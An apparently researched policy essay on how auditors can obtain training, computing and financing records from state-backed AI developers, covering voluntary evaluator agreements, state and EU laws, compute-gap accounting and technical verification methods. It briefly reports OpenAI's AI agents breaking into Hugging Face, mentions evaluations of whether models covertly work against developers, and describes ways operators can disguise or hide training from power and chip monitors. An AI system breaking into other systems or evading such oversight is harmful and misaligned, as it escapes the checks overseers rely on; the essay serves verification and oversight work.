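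The PCAOB seems to have had no equivalent of the whistleblower's database. It could interview staff and compare working papers with one another, but it would have trouble noticing a document that someone had removed from every file. An auditor of an AI developer might find missing computing logs easier to detect than missing correspondence, because a cloud provider's bills, a chip supplier's deliveries and a data centre's electricity use all partly record the same facts. Even if these records are incomplete, a bill for 50 million chip-hours that are missing from the developer's logs is enough reason for the auditor to ask whether entries were removed.

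### When the firm prefers to leave

A delisting partly solves the problem that the 2020 Act addresses. PetroChina's audit papers stay closed to inspection after it leaves New York, but the exchange no longer offers its shares. This leaves investors, the main group that American law set out to protect, less exposed.

Excluding a developer from a market doesn't remove every risk its AI poses to people there. If a state-owned developer withdraws from Europe or the United States to avoid showing its training records, customers there stop depending on its services, but it can go on training models at home, and someone could still use one in a cyberattack that harms people abroad. Exclusion may even reduce what foreigners know about the developer, because it loses the foreign customers, lenders and suppliers who held some of its records. A market-access condition for AI therefore protects buyers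 fairly well, but it protects everyone else only if the developer stays in the market.

Exclusion is also harder to apply to some AI products than to shares. An exchange can stop trading in a stock, but a government can't recall an openly published model that people have already downloaded. The government has more control over a developer's hosted services, access to foreign capital and supply of advanced chips.

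Good evidence that the threat works on AI developers would be a state-backed developer opening a record it had refused to show, after a government or group of large buyers set a date beyond which it could not sell without showing it. The developer would have to open the record before that date while similar developers outside the rule kept theirs closed, and an independent source would have to confirm that the record was complete. A case in which inspectors caught one altered log and the developer was then barred from selling would be more persuasive than several clean reports, because it would show that inspectors could detect tampering and that someone was willing to enforce the rule.

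The count of developers should include those that leave the market. Suppose ten state-backed developers serve a market. When the rule takes effect, the four with the most to hide withdraw and the other six pass inspection. The regulator could truthfully report that it had inspected every developer in the market, even though it had seen no records from the four that left.

The American condition on G42's chip supply will partly test whether the threat of exclusion can open records, because it has a set date, April 2027, and G42 badly wants the chips it could lose. But G42's response will provide little evidence about access to records unless renewed approval depends on opening them.

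## What auditors of AI developers can obtain in 2026

By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let outside evaluators see some of their unreleased models, internal tools and training material, though no law required them to. Illinois has passed the first American law that makes large AI developers hire an auditor, but the audits don't start until 2028. The European Commission can already demand records from some developers, but a private auditor gets access this way only if the Commission appoints it. None of these laws mentions sovereign wealth funds, so their effect on a state-backed developer depends on how they define a developer and where that developer does business.

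### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors receive the reports.

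The outside auditor's job is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. An auditor could do that without seeing any loan agreements, and perhaps without knowing how many computers the developer has. According to National Law Review, the Accord creates no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of checking compliance. The Accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the results or set standards for auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, so a company could keep its promise while showing its auditor very little.

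No state-owned developer signed the Accord. It commits Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI but not MGX, the Abu Dhabi company that has invested in all three, so auditors still cannot obtain MGX's own files about these investments.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had already promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with four research organisations. The table draws on Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

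| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Access described so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Test safeguards and the models' behaviour | Watching training, speaking to staff, examining how Anthropic builds and deploys models |
| Anthropic | METR | Embedded safety evaluation | Hardware, offices, internal tools and systems, but not model architectures |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour, records of interventions |
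| OpenAI | METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | "Agreed access", which OpenAI has not defined |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study models' inner workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo has published the most about its terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If other employees approach the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers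 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. According to terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These are useful protections. In the Manchester City case, outsiders learned that the club had refused to produce documents only because judges insisted on publishing a ruling.

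Critics say OpenAI has not delivered the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR proposed in October. The critics seem right about the promise, since few employees need advance approval to talk to a colleague. thezvi thinks the agreements may still satisfy the Accord, which asks for much less.

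Access is also of limited use to an evaluator with too few staff. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), although it recently secured commitments of about $71 million.

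Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic has said publicly that evaluators' funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, CNBC reports. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation.

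None of the published descriptions mentions share agreements, loans or contracts for computing power. The evaluators study how models behave and how well the developers monitor them, and they could do this thoroughly without learning that a shareholder runs a second cluster elsewhere. They also do not appear to have the authority to examine any system or decision that Brundage and colleagues consider necessary for ruling out an undisclosed training run.

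### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that three safety researchers it had fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied firing them for raising concerns and said the breach went beyond what they had described publicly. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages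 with the outside researcher to disappear.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He says the company told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a joint letter, the three said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also said Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in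 open letter*.

OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would settle the matter. The accounts are also partly compatible, because Korbak could have been doing his job by talking to METR and still have broken a rule about what to share. Security-minded people routinely use disappearing messages, so using them doesn't necessarily suggest concealment. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later.

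The effect on other employees could last longer. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that OpenAI will search their phones. Even if OpenAI had good reason to fire all three, employees who don't know the reason can't easily tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. Employees of a state-owned developer may have more to fear, as the Saudi fund's consultants did when they refused to give documents to the US Senate.

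### What the Illinois Act gives an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes audits mandatory rather than by invitation. The governor signed it on 7 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires annual audits from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

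The audit requirement applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety rules, such as publishing a plan for catastrophic risks and following it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

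Under the Act, the auditor "shall be granted access to all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. That should cover risk assessments, test results and security records. Access to computing logs is less certain, but an auditor could argue that it needs them to check whether the developer has trained a model that its safety plan leaves out. It might use the same argument to request a loan agreement for extra chips, but only if it had some reason to think that the chips trained such a model. The Act doesn't mention financing records, and most would have no bearing on compliance.

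Developers can restrict copying and note-taking, or make the auditor work on their premises, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or the "national security of the United States". These restrictions don't let developers withhold documents from the auditor. Developers may also redact the reports they publish, on similar grounds or to comply with federal or state law. Neither provision covers foreign secrecy laws, so a Chinese developer could call its training data a trade secret but couldn't cite China's data law to justify a redaction.

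The access clause doesn't specify who must grant access, which makes it weaker than it looks. A developer can be penalized for failing to have an independent audit, but the Act has no separate penalty for refusing the auditor a document. The state's Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary records doesn't meet the law's requirement. No court has tested this argument, and only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An auditor can describe a refusal in the report, but the Act doesn't let the auditor ask a judge to order disclosure.

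The Act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to state officials, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list omits the outside auditor, which looks like a serious omission after the dispute at OpenAI. An employee who gave an auditor a document without permission might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

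From 1 January 2027, a large developer must also file a statement with the state's emergency management agency before it develops, deploys or operates one of these models in Illinois. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of the developer, and anyone who did in the previous five years. This is the only ownership record that the Act explicitly requires. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

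### California, New York and the bills still pending

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating AI auditors as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider the auditors' expertise and independence, and devise a procedure for removing those that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. The law gives auditors no right of access to anything, and it expressly states that it does not require any developer to hire one, as the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows.

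A companion bill, AB 1405, became law on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CIO Dive reports that it creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency. The two laws resemble the PCAOB's supervision of accounting firms, but California's AI developers, unlike listed companies, don't need an audit. A developer may still want one if it expects the audit to help its defence, because SB 813 makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm that its model caused.

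New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's earlier law on frontier models, it requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general enforces it. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Cooley. An auditor could compare what a developer tells the state with what it tells customers, but couldn't use either law to get the records behind those statements.

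Older legal powers may produce more records than these new laws in the near future. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over about 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, ITPro reports. If the case continues, his lawyers can demand relevant documents that OpenAI has not volunteered. The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an inquiry into several AI developers, can also compel companies to produce documents. Neither is acting for a private auditor or has to publish what it obtains.

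In July 2026, US Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, which would give government-approved evaluators a formal role. The policy group Fathom, which helped draft language for the bill, wants governments to license evaluators so that evaluators don't approve everything to keep a developer's business. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had supported the part of the bill on evaluators. The bill had not become law by then, so it gave auditors no access.

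Australia may go further. In a letter to the prime minister, a parliamentary committee has recommended independent safety audits in which experts could enter leading developers' systems and would have to report risks and incidents to the government. It also recommended that companies be allowed to train frontier models in Australia only if they let the country's signals intelligence agency see new models early. The government had said it hoped to introduce legislation by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which summarises a report by ABC News. The condition on training would give Australia leverage over a foreign developer only if the developer wanted to use Australian data centres instead of training its models at home.

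### The European Commission's power to ask

The EU AI Act of 2024 grants the strongest power to obtain information of any AI law now in force. Under Article 91, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks) for the model's technical documentation and any other information needed to judge whether the provider has complied with the Act. The documentation covers the training data, the amount of computing used and how long training took.

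If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also use this power to investigate Europe-wide risks from the most capable models. A private specialist appointed this way would be in much the same position as the English football regulator's outside experts.

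Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, gives misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market, which could threaten a developer with wealthy owners more than a fine would.

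The Commission can send Article 91 requests only to the provider or its representative in the EU, so it can't use them to demand a bank's loan file or a cloud company's logs. The football regulator, by contrast, can write to "any person". The Commission could ask a developer for its own copy of an agreement with its owner, but it would have to show that the agreement was necessary for judging compliance. An agreement about the chips that trained a model sold in Europe might qualify, but one about who appoints the directors probably wouldn't.

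The Act also generally excludes research and development before a model reaches the European market, which is a large gap for an auditor who suspects a secret training run. The Commission has little basis for asking about a model that a developer trains in Riyadh and never offers in Europe. The Illinois law could be more useful for finding such a model, if Illinois had jurisdiction over the developer, because the law defines developers by what they train and covers risks from models they use only internally.

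### When a law doesn't mention state ownership

A law that doesn't mention state-owned companies normally covers them on the same terms as other companies. If they are exempt, the law doesn't apply to them at all. A law can still apply to a state-owned company when sovereign immunity prevents a court from enforcing it.

The Illinois Act does not mention foreign governments, but its definitions come close to exempting them. A developer must be a "person", defined by a list of companies, partnerships and other bodies that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". A ministry that trained a model itself would therefore fall outside the Act. The more natural reading includes a state-owned company, because it is still a company. Its lawyers could argue that the word "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental, but this argument seems to fit a sovereign fund that forms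 part of the government better than a company that sells a chatbot.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, includes public authorities and agencies in its definition of a provider, so government ownership does not exempt a developer. Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor is responsible. Having an army as a customer would not exempt a model that also serves ordinary customers. But the exclusion refers to AI "systems" and not to the models inside them, so a developer might still dispute access to records of work done only for the army.

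### Applying the rules to HUMAIN and DeepSeek

A private auditor has no legal right today to demand records from HUMAIN, the Saudi state-owned developer, or DeepSeek, the Chinese developer with some state investors. Neither company signed the White House Accord, but either could sign a contract like Apollo's, which would determine what the auditor could obtain.

If HUMAIN offers a general-purpose model in the EU, the Commission can use Article 91 to demand the model's technical documentation and ask about the computing used for it. The Public Investment Fund, HUMAIN's majority shareholder, would not have to answer such a request. The maximum fine might also be too small to concern the owners. Unless HUMAIN's turnover exceeded €500 million, the limit would be €15 million, less than 1 percent of the $2.6 billion in cash that Aramco is contributing this year. A ban would matter more, but only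 if HUMAIN had many European customers.

In Illinois, HUMAIN would probably meet the revenue test even if its own sales were small. The law counts affiliates' revenue, including that of companies under common control, and the Saudi state controls both HUMAIN and Aramco. It is less clear whether HUMAIN has trained a model above the computing threshold and whether it does anything in Illinois. If both are true, from January it will have to file a statement naming the fund and Aramco as owners. An auditor would learn almost nothing new from the statement, since both shareholders have announced their stakes. From 2028 HUMAIN would also have to hire an auditor, who could ask for the company's safety records but would have trouble getting the fund's agreements.

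DeepSeek publishes many of its models, so an auditor can download one, study its inner workings and test it without asking permission. Most evaluators of closed American models have less access to the model itself. But the published files don't include complete training data, computing logs or investment agreements, and an auditor can't use them to find models that DeepSeek hasn't released.

An auditor's right to see training records can depend on how much computing the training used. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (a number the model uses in processing a piece of text) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but only 12 percent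 of the Illinois threshold. An outsider can estimate these numbers for a published model, but for an unpublished one, an official would need the training records to establish that the law entitles an auditor to see them.

The EU threshold matters to DeepSeek because the Act excuses providers of free, open models from much of the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. If DeepSeek offered a model above the threshold in Europe, it would owe the full documentation and would need a representative in the EU who could supply it. It might also need Beijing's permission to send records stored in China, and China's order in the Nuctech case makes that permission uncertain.

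Illinois would learn little about DeepSeek's state investors. If the law applied, the company would have to name its founder and the partnership that holds its second-round investors' shares. China Mobile's indirect stake and the national AI fund's stake are both well below the 5 percent threshold. The fund's stake was probably about 0.3 percent at the price implied by Korrun's filing. Yet an auditor would want to read the agreement that gave the fund its voting rights more than any other financing record.

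## The powers needed for training and financing records

The power an auditor needs depends on who holds a record and why they might refuse to show it. DeepSeek might withhold its computing logs to protect its methods, while China's national AI fund might withhold its investment agreement because the Chinese government considers it confidential.

In the table, a scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches it.

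| Record | Likely holders | Likely obstacle | Power required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data inventories | Developer, data suppliers | Trade secrets, data-export laws, or no inventory at all | Duty to keep a dated inventory; review on site |
| Cluster scheduler logs | Developer, cloud provider, shareholder that lends machines | The logs list military work, or the operator overwrote them | Duty to keep logs that binds every operator |
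| Checkpoints | Developer | Fear of theft; deletion | Duty to save them at set intervals; testing in a secure room; fingerprints held elsewhere |
| Test results | Developer, outside testers | Selective disclosure; testers' confidentiality agreements | Duty to disclose every test, including abandoned ones; release of testers from confidentiality |
| Incident reports | Developer, customers, security agencies | Fear of lawsuits; national security | Reporting deadline; interviews; whistleblower protection |
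| Ownership registers | Company registries, shareholders | Nominee owners; private voting agreements | Power to make shareholders name the real owners and disclose voting agreements |
| Grant and loan agreements | Ministry, state fund, bank, developer | Official secrecy; immunity | The funder's signature and an immunity waiver, or a treaty |
| Subsidised-computing contracts | Shareholder, data-centre operator, chip supplier | The auditor doesn't know that they exist | Power to request whole categories of documents from suppliers and owners |
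| Customer contracts | Customers, developer | Confidentiality clauses; government customers | Audit clause in every large contract; power to question customers |
| Bank transfers | Banks, payer, treasury | Bank secrecy; each bank sees only part of the route | Regulator's demand or court order in each country involved |

Several of these obstacles arise even when no one refuses access. An auditor with a right of access cannot read a log that the operator overwrote after 30 days.

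### A gap in the computing accounts

Suppose a developer declares that it used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The auditor knows from purchase invoices that the developer's cluster has 50,000 chips, and the developer says the cluster ran for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. The auditor estimates that each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

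50,000 × 7,776,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations

The difference is about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly enough to train the declared model a second time.

The gap matters because the Illinois audit requirement applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 US executive order temporarily used the same threshold to decide which companies had to report their training, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The developer says it is 20 percent below the threshold. If more than 2 × 10²⁵ of the missing operations went into the same model, that model is above the threshold. If they all went into a second model, both models are below it, and the developer might not have to undergo an audit even after admitting to all the missing operations.

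The gap is easier to compare with logs and invoices when measured in chip-hours. The cluster supplied 108 million chip-hours, and the declared run needed 55.6 million at the estimated speed. Evidence that about 38.6 million of the remaining 52.4 million went to other work would be enough to show that the model stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

| Use of the cluster | Chip-hours (millions) | Developer's record | Evidence from outside |
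|---|---:|---|---|
| Declared training run | 55.6 | Scheduler logs, checkpoints | Partial rerun by the auditor |
| Answering customers' requests | 22.0 | Usage logs | Customers' invoices and payments |
| Failed or repeated training | 6.0 | Error reports, abandoned checkpoints | Usually none |
| Idle or under repair | 9.0 | Maintenance records | Electricity bills, repair invoices |
| Rented to a university | 4.0 | Rental contract | The university's invoice and job records |
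| Unexplained | 11.4 | None | None |

Even if every unexplained chip-hour went into the declared model, its total would be about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. But the failed attempts used another 0.9 × 10²⁵. If the law counts them as part of training the model, the total could be 1.05 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. The developer is also the only source of information about those attempts, so the auditor should examine them most closely.

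The result also depends on the estimate of the chips' speed. If their theoretical maximum is 10¹⁵ operations a second, the auditor has assumed 40 percent efficiency. A developer could explain the gap by saying that the declared run occupied the whole cluster for 90 days at 21 percent efficiency. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends assuming that declared work ran efficiently, so that a developer can't use claimed waste to hide other work. It reports that training commonly reaches about 50 percent efficiency. At 50 percent, the declared run would need only 44.4 million chip-hours, and the same evidence would allow for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

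An honest but inefficient developer would then fail the check. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers become more efficient, possibly with compensation, but a state-owned developer may not want foreign auditors studying how it runs its machines. It would be more practical to let the developer show how efficient it is by rerunning part of the work while the auditor watches.

### Technical checks on training claims

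The auditor can test the declared training run without simply trusting the logs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced proof of training data, a procedure that lets a developer give an outsider convincing evidence of which data produced a model. It depends on records the developer makes during training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) lists the main ones as the training code and settings, the order of the data, and regular snapshots of the model's weights. The developer gives the auditor fingerprints of these files and keeps the files themselves.

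Later, the auditor picks some pairs of neighbouring snapshots. A computing cluster that both sides trust loads the earlier snapshot, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the later snapshot. Choi and colleagues added two checks. The developer commits in advance to the random numbers used in training, which makes it harder to fabricate a training history afterwards. The auditor can also test whether a snapshot does unusually well on the data that the developer says it had just been trained on, because models briefly overfit to recent examples. In their experiments, these checks caught every attack then known from earlier research.

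Auditors can save computing time by rerunning only a sample of the training. Suppose the declared run consists of 1,000 stretches between snapshots, the developer has falsified 10 percent of them, and the auditor reruns 20 at random. The chance of picking at least one false stretch is about 88 percent. The reruns would still keep 1,000 of the same chips busy for about 46 days. They also need suitable hardware, because results can differ slightly between chips and even between runs on the same chip. Baker and colleagues think auditors can control or allow for these differences, but warn that someone could invent an attack that the current checks don't catch.

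A successful rerun would confirm the 8 × 10²⁵ operations that the developer declared. It wouldn't explain the other 7.6 × 10²⁵.

Cryptography could reduce how much the developer has to reveal. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that certify every step of training and others that certify only one property of the result. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls proof of the full process "prohibitively expensive" for large language models. In its alternative, the developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses some text. Without revealing the model's weights, the developer then proves how well it predicts that text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the benchmarked parts of the calculation took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second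 to check.

This would stop a developer from adjusting its model after seeing the test. It wouldn't show which data the developer used or how many operations the training took, so it can't establish whether the model crossed a legal threshold.

Proofs about data are more practical for fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer commits to a dataset, proves that each batch came from it and that each update followed the agreed method, and combines these proofs into one short proof. The method covers only the parameters that fine-tuning changes. *ZKPROV* (2025) adds an outside authority, such as a hospital, that certifies a dataset, and users receive a proof linking the model's answer to that dataset. Both methods suit a developer that wants to show it used approved data, but neither would reveal a model the developer never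 mentioned.

Signed records are simpler. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign a statement tied to the exact model file. The statement would list the data versions, code, settings, chip type, start and end times, and a fingerprint of the training logs. The signature identifies who made the statement and exposes later changes to the logs, but the statement could still be false.

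### Measuring the machines

To find undeclared work, an auditor needs evidence about the whole cluster. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which produces a rhythm in a data centre's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that finds this rhythm using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

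They also tested eight ways of disguising training. The most effective hid it in up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87 percent of those runs. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. These figures are encouraging, but they come from a model of a data centre, not a real one. Ordinary work with a regular rhythm, such as processing customers' requests in bulk, could also set off the alarm.

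Measuring how much computing took place is harder. The same amount of electricity can support very different numbers of operations, depending on choices that the operator controls and a power meter can't detect. In their separate study of hidden computing, Kimpson and colleagues measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips. If an auditor had a power meter and confirmation of the number format used for the declared work, an operator could still hide operations equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's capacity. Their calculations couldn't rule out 116 percent, which is possible because hidden work might use a faster format.

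Under much stricter conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9 percent. The auditor had to rerun the declared work and know the chip's clock speed, and the researchers had to assume that the hidden work resembled two particular AI workloads. No method of confirming the clock speed is ready for use. Even a 5.9 percent limit would be too imprecise for the invented cluster. If each of its chips can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, 5.9 percent of the cluster's capacity over 90 days is about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the gap of 2 × 10²⁵ between the declared amount and the legal threshold. This calculation is only illustrative because the researchers studied single chips and didn't extend their limit to a whole data centre.

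An auditor could also compare the electric current supplied to a chip with the pattern of each declared job. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), this worked when the reference set included every declared workload. An alarm meant only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, so an auditor would still need to check logs or ask staff to find out what had happened.

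*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that issue receipts for their work. A developer could combine the receipts to show that it had trained no model above a given size, which is what the auditor wants to know. But Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get round both chip-based checks and external sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Receipts also cover only the chips that issue them, so if a shareholder lent the developer machines in a second building, the receipts wouldn't reveal them.

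### A customer reimbursed by the treasury

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer's books record $500 million from a state telecom company for a year of AI services. The treasury has reimbursed the telecom company for $400 million of it. Each set of books contains a different part of the transaction:

| Whose books | What they record |
|---|---|
| Developer | $500 million received from the telecom company for AI services |
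| Telecom company | $500 million paid to the developer; $400 million received from the treasury |
| Treasury | $400 million paid to the telecom company, perhaps as support for "digital infrastructure" |

The developer's ledger is accurate and matches the contract, the invoice and the bank statement. If the auditor asks the telecom company whether it paid $500 million, the company can truthfully confirm it. The $400 million never passes through the developer's accounts, and the developer's staff may not know about it. Manchester City's files were more revealing because, according to the disciplinary commission, the club itself had planned the disguised funding.

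The auditor therefore has to ask the telecom company whether anyone has reimbursed it, guaranteed the payment or compensated it in some other way. A request for "the $400 million transfer" would be too narrow, because the treasury might have paid in instalments, included the money in a larger grant or accepted a smaller dividend. A finance officer at the company should sign the answer, and the auditor should compare it with bank statements from before and after the payment to the developer.

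The reimbursement wouldn't prove that the sale was a sham, because the treasury might reimburse any company that buys AI services from any supplier. In that case the developer won a real customer in a subsidised market. The arrangement looks more like support for the developer if the subsidy covered only that developer's services, if officials agreed to the subsidy before the telecom company signed, or if the telecom company hardly used what it bought.

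A fair-price check like the Premier League's wouldn't necessarily reveal the state's funding. If the services were worth $500 million, the price would look normal, and only the reimbursement would show that the state had covered 80 percent of it. A lender would want to know this, because a change in the state's budget could remove most of the developer's income from that customer.

Auditors can use some of the same evidence in the training and financing investigations. The usage logs that account for 22 million chip-hours in the training example could also show how much work the developer did for the telecom company.

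### Which instruments can supply the powers

These examples and the earlier disputes suggest ten powers. The table shows how far a contract, a statute or a treaty can supply each one.

| Power | Contract | Statute | Treaty | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping duty | Yes, for signatories | Yes, within its reach | Yes, if states pass matching laws | Storage, staff time and a new target for spies |
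| Reach to owners and suppliers | Only if they sign | Yes, mainly within the country | Yes, for ministries | Slower deals; some suppliers refuse |
| Sworn interviews | Interviews, but not a new crime of lying | Yes | Can admit foreign interviewers | Staff time and legal advice |
| Whistleblower protection | Against the employer | Against the employer and domestic prosecution | Can cover prosecution by the owning state | False reports and leaks |
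| Copies outside the owning state | Yes, if export laws allow | As a condition of market entry | Can secure export permission | Another place from which to steal records |
| Immunity waiver and arbitration consent | Yes, from an authorised signatory | As a condition of market entry | Yes | Some state-backed developers stay away |
| Secure review by cleared auditors | For trade secrets | For trade and domestic state secrets | For another state's secrets | Secure rooms, vetting and a smaller choice of auditors |
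| Deadlines | Yes | Yes | Yes, but hard to enforce | Rushed answers and disputes over extensions |
| Graded penalties | Fees, suspension, expulsion | Fines, sales bans, prosecution | Loss of the treaty's benefits | Harm to customers; retaliation |
| Published "could not verify" finding | Yes | Yes, even over a contract's objection | Yes, unless states keep a veto | Suspicion of developers with innocent reasons |

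Every row is covered by at least one of the three instruments, but powers that are easier to obtain by contract are usually less effective against an unwilling owner.

### Creating records before a dispute

Officials may need a developer's records to apply the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the duty to keep records shouldn't depend on that threshold. The size of a cluster is easier to establish than the number of operations it has run. The 50,000 chips in the example could pass 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days, so the law or contract could require the developer to start keeping records when it assembles a cluster of that size.

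The duty should cover whoever runs the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that data-centre operators keep a registry of the workloads on their chips. If the operator is a separate company, an auditor can compare this registry with the developer's own records, although the two are less independent if the operator is a shareholder in the developer.

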